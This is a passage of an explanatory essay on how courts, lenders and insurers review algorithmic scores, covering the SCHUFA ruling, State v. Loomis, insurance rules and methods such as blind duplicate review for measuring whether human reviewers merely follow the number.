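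These duties don't apply yet because an amending law postponed them. That law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October, the European standards bodies had published only one of the required standards, which covers quality management, so suppliers still have no agreed specification for human oversight.

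### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made it harder for companies to avoid this rule by having an employee sign each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

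In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected this argument and held that the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. The court relied on the German court's description of the facts, in which a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that Article 22 applied even if bank employees took part, because they nearly always followed the score.

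The ruling doesn't ban such scores. The law allows exceptions, and the CJEU sent the case back for the German court to decide whether an exception in national law applied. Where Article 22 applies, people are entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind the score. Under the main exceptions, they can also contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

The SCHUFA test depends on what reviewers do with a number rather than what their job description allows, so it is clearly better than a rule that only requires a human signature. It still can't establish whether reviewers think independently, because bank staff who would have refused the same applicants from their accounts alone would also appear to follow the score in almost every case. The test may also give companies a bad incentive, since a lender could approve a few low-scoring applicants just to show that the score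 isn't decisive.

### Warnings to American judges

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a six-year prison sentence imposed after the trial judge had mentioned the defendant's high COMPAS score. The defendant, Eric Loomis, objected that he couldn't examine how the program worked. *The Code of Justice* describes this secrecy as the central issue in the case. The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS but required any report containing its scores to warn them that:

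- the company treats its method as a trade secret;
- the scores rely on group data and can't identify a particular high-risk individual;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had validated it for Wisconsin;
- some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- its developers designed it for decisions by prison and probation authorities, not for sentencing.

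These warnings give a judge good reason to give the score less weight, but they don't specify how much less. In Vaccaro and Waldo's COMPAS experiment, the written warning made no significant difference to accuracy.

The Wisconsin court also barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider it for other purposes, such as deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but must explain which other factors support the sentence. A judge must therefore use the score for one question and disregard it for another. Judges who had seen an inadmissible settlement demand found it difficult to disregard that number.

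### Human review of insurance claims

American rules on insurance are strictest about refusals of medical care. A California law in force since January 2025 allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 goes further by requiring the insurer's medical director to exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare issued guidance for Medicare Advantage plans that applies directly to programs such as nH Predict. An insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but it can't end coverage on the prediction alone and must assess the patient's actual condition.

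The words "solely" and "alone" leave the same gap as the 2010 agreement with Allstate, because a physician could read the whole chart and still give the forecast a weight of 0.9. Arizona's requirement of independent judgment is the most relevant here, but the law provides no measure of independence.

Adjusters who value claims face looser rules, although Claims Journal's *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (2026) reports that surveys by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners found widespread use of AI to estimate claims. Under the association's model bulletin of 2023, which about half the states have adopted, insurers are to govern their AI systems through a written programme, and the ordinary laws on unfair claims handling still apply. The bulletin doesn't require a person to review each payment, but it lists the extent of human involvement in the final decision among the factors that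 determine how strict an insurer's controls should be. An insurer could therefore cite its adjusters as a reason for lighter controls on the software, even if their figures are nearly always close to the software's.

### Responsibility and oversight in China and Ontario

Zhang Jun, the president of China's top court, told the national legislature on 9 March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, as Caixin reports. The effect of this principle on judges' independence is hard to predict. Judges who can't blame the program have a reason to check its figure, but they may feel safest staying close to it if they expect criticism for an unusual sentence, particularly in courts where a departure alerts the leadership.

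The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) says judges and police officers may come to rely too much on AI because they are short of time and resources, don't understand the system, or are reluctant to depart from its recommendation. Making judges responsible doesn't give them more time or a better understanding of the software.

No Canadian government has yet passed a law on the use of AI by police or criminal courts. In October 2026 the Law Commission of Ontario, a law reform body, made 29 recommendations for the province. They include compulsory public disclosure of AI systems, impact assessments, continuous auditing and guarantees of judicial independence, according to the journalist Jacqueline So (2026), in *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice*. The commission's *Project Overview* (2026) adds a public register and a dedicated supervisory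 body. Continuous auditing is the most promising of these for human review, if the auditors examine judges' decisions as well as the software. Auditors who examined only the software could confirm that its recommendations are accurate on average and still miss that judges follow its mistakes.

### Why a minimal review looks fair

Public opinion is unlikely to force courts to review algorithms properly. In earlier experiments, reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that ordinary people consider proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, then tested whether giving a human the final say would remove this gap. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm,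 or by a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. The judge's review was either thorough or brief, according to NJB's announcement of a seminar on the research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*.

Human review eliminated the gap even when the judge's scrutiny was minimal. Chen and colleagues warn that this could lead to "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate.

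In a court with 10,000 cases a year, a 15-minute review of each recommendation would take 2,500 hours of judges' time, and a one-minute review about 170. If the public considers both equally fair, the extra 2,330 hours gain the court no public trust. Complaints won't reveal which kind of review the court uses, because a defendant seldom knows how long the judge spent on the file.

The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals, who still saw some difference in fairness between a human judge and a human reviewing an algorithm. A population-wide average could hide that remaining distrust. Missing it would be serious in the United States because Black people are over-represented among criminal defendants. The participants were also judging other people's cases, and someone whose own liberty was at stake might care more about how thorough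 the review was.

### Why override rates mislead

If perceived fairness can't be used to tell a real review from a nominal one, an institution has to examine the decisions themselves. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect. We'd expect a low rate whether reviewers rubber-stamp the program's recommendations or actually agree with them, though many people would take it as proof of rubber-stamping.

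Suppose that reviewers in one office see a program's number and finish within 10% of it in 95% of cases. To interpret this, we need to know how often they would finish that close without seeing it. If blind reviewers, who have the same files but not the number, finish within 10% of it in 60% of cases, then seeing the number accounts for the other 35 percentage points. The table compares this office with two others.

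| Office | Near the number, blind | Near the number, informed | Override rate | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% | 5% | 35 |
| B | 93% | 95% | 5% | 2 |
| C | 20% | 70% | 30% | 50 |

Here an override means a decision that differs from the AI's number by more than 10%. Offices A and B have the same override rate, but the number hardly affects decisions in B. The number changes the most decisions in Office C, even though C overrides six times as often as A or B and so looks the most independent.

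Part of the 35-point gap in office A may be warranted. The shares can be converted into an approximate weight if the distances between blind decisions and the number follow a bell curve centred on zero. When 60% of blind decisions fall within the 10% limit, the limit is 0.84 standard deviations from the centre. When 95% of informed decisions do, it is 1.96. Giving the number a weight of w shrinks every distance to (1 − w) of what it was, so

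1 − w = 0.84/1.96 ≈ 0.43

and w is about 0.57. If the warranted weight is 0.57, the whole gap is justified. If it is only 0.3, reviewers who weighed the number properly would finish near it in about 77% of cases. In that event 17 of the 35 points are warranted and the other 18 are excess reliance.

Very different behaviour could produce the same percentages. Every reviewer might move a little over halfway to the AI's number, or most might adopt it while a few ignore it. An auditor should therefore record the reviewers' actual figures as well as the share that fall within a limit. The gap also includes the effect of any pressure to stay close to the number, and only a confidential valuation would separate that effect from anchoring.

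### Blind duplicate review

The most direct way to get the blind percentage is to have a second person review a random sample of files without seeing the program's number. The program still runs on every file, but the institution stores its output where the blind reviewer can't see it, which Wang and Baiocchi call silent deployment. The institution should randomly assign reviewers from the same pool to blind or informed review, because otherwise the gap between the two groups might only reflect a difference in experience.

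Removing the number takes more than deleting one field, because a prosecutor's demand may be based on it, a colleague may have mentioned it in a note, and review dates may depend on it. If these traces stay in the file, the blind reviewers are partly informed and the measured gap will be too small.

A single pair of decisions reveals little, since two judges often disagree about the same file anyway. With 200 blind and 200 informed decisions, the 35-point gap in office A would have a margin of error of about 7 points. That is precise enough to show that seeing the number affects decisions, but in office B the same sample would be too small to distinguish a 2-point gap from none.

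Blind review has an ethical advantage over most experiments because the affected person can still receive the ordinary decision. But the institution then holds a second decision that may be much more favourable to that person. If the official sentence is 32 months and a blind judge would have imposed 18, it is hard to defend keeping the second figure only as research data. An insurer could agree in advance to send any large discrepancy to a third reviewer and to raise the payment if that reviewer supports the higher figure. A court has less freedom because an unofficial second sentence might become a ground of appeal. It could use closed cases instead, though judges may take less care when their decisions have no effect.

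### Altered numbers in training files

Blind review compares seeing a number with not seeing one. To learn how decisions respond to the size of the number, an institution can vary it, as Vaccaro and Waldo did with online workers. An insurer might give its adjusters a closed injury claim as a training exercise, with a recommendation of $8,000 in half the copies and $12,000 in the rest. If the average valuations are $9,100 and $11,300, the anchoring index is 2,200/4,000, or 0.55.

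That index is informative only when compared with a warranted weight, and changing the numbers can spoil the comparison. If the altered figures are less reliable than the ones adjusters normally see, Collins's objection about misled participants applies here too. The insurer can avoid this problem if it has an agreed value for each closed claim, for example from a panel of experts. It would add an error drawn at random from the program's past errors to each agreed value, and show the result as the recommendation. The figures would then be as reliable as those in ordinary work, so the same warranted weight would apply.

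Airport security uses a related method. Scanners sometimes insert an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag to check whether the screener notices it. This is acceptable because the screener immediately learns that the weapon was not real, and the passenger loses a few seconds at most.

Altering a recommendation in a live criminal case would be indefensible, because it could keep a defendant in prison longer. The altered files must therefore stay out of live work, and the institution needs a reliable way to keep staff from mistaking one for a real claim.

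Such exercises also involve deceiving staff to some extent. Staff can agree in general to exercises in which some numbers are wrong, and learn afterwards which ones were. But adjusters who know that a file may be a test will probably check it more carefully than an ordinary claim late in a busy week, so the exercise is likely to understate how much they rely on the program. Because measures of individual susceptibility to anchoring are unreliable, employers should use the results to judge their procedures, not to discipline anyone.

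### Reviewers who use a program for months

A number's influence may change as reviewers get used to it. They may check it less, tire of alerts, or learn when to trust it. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that together describe such changes. Their definitions concern outcomes, such as a patient's health, but the same comparisons work for the share of decisions near the recommended number. Suppose an insurer randomly divides its adjusters into four groups and compares them in the twelfth month.

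| Group | Decisions near the number in month 12 |
|---|---|
| Never sees the number | 60% |
| Sees it for the first time in month 12 | 80% |
| Has seen it all year | 95% |
| Saw it for 11 months, then lost it | 70% |

The *immediate effect* compares first-time users with people who have never seen the number, and is 20 points here. The *habituation effect* compares long-term users with first-time users, and adds another 15. The two add up to the *global effect* of 35 points, the gap in office A. The *skilling effect* compares adjusters who have lost the program with those who never had it. It is 10 points, so a year with the program has changed how adjusters value claims even when they can't see its figure.

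This last effect is a problem for blind duplicate review. If the blind reviewers are colleagues who normally use the program, they will choose a figure near the program's in 70% of cases rather than 60%, and the measured gap will shrink from 35 points to 25. The missing 10 points are harmful if adjusters have absorbed a bad program's errors, but may not be if they have learned from a good one.

Trials that randomise cases rather than people, as the Dane County trial did, can't separate these effects. Imai and colleagues tested whether commissioners' earlier cases affected their later ones and found no evidence that they did. As Wang and Baiocchi note, however, Imai and colleagues acknowledged that the test might have been too weak to detect an effect. Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design, in which some reviewers always have the program, some never do, and others gain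 or lose it at staggered dates. Researchers can then measure all four effects over time.

The design assumes that nobody updates the program during the trial, but Allstate reviewed its Colossus curves every 12 to 18 months. The design also needs more reviewers than a county court with a handful of commissioners could supply, though naviHealth, with about 2,000 care coordinators, could easily fill every group.

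The trial raises harder ethical questions than the other two methods because the decisions are real. For months, a patient's coverage or a defendant's bail may depend partly on which group the reviewer belongs to. As in a medical trial, that is defensible while experts don't know whether the program helps, and the trial should stop early if one group's decisions turn out to be clearly worse. But unlike patients in a medical trial, who can usually refuse to take part, a defendant at a bail hearing can't choose a different commissioner, so an independent body should approve the trial and the court should announce it publicly. A supervisor should also check the decisions of the group that loses the program before they take effect, because reviewers who have stopped reading files closely could harm claimants and defendants while working without it.
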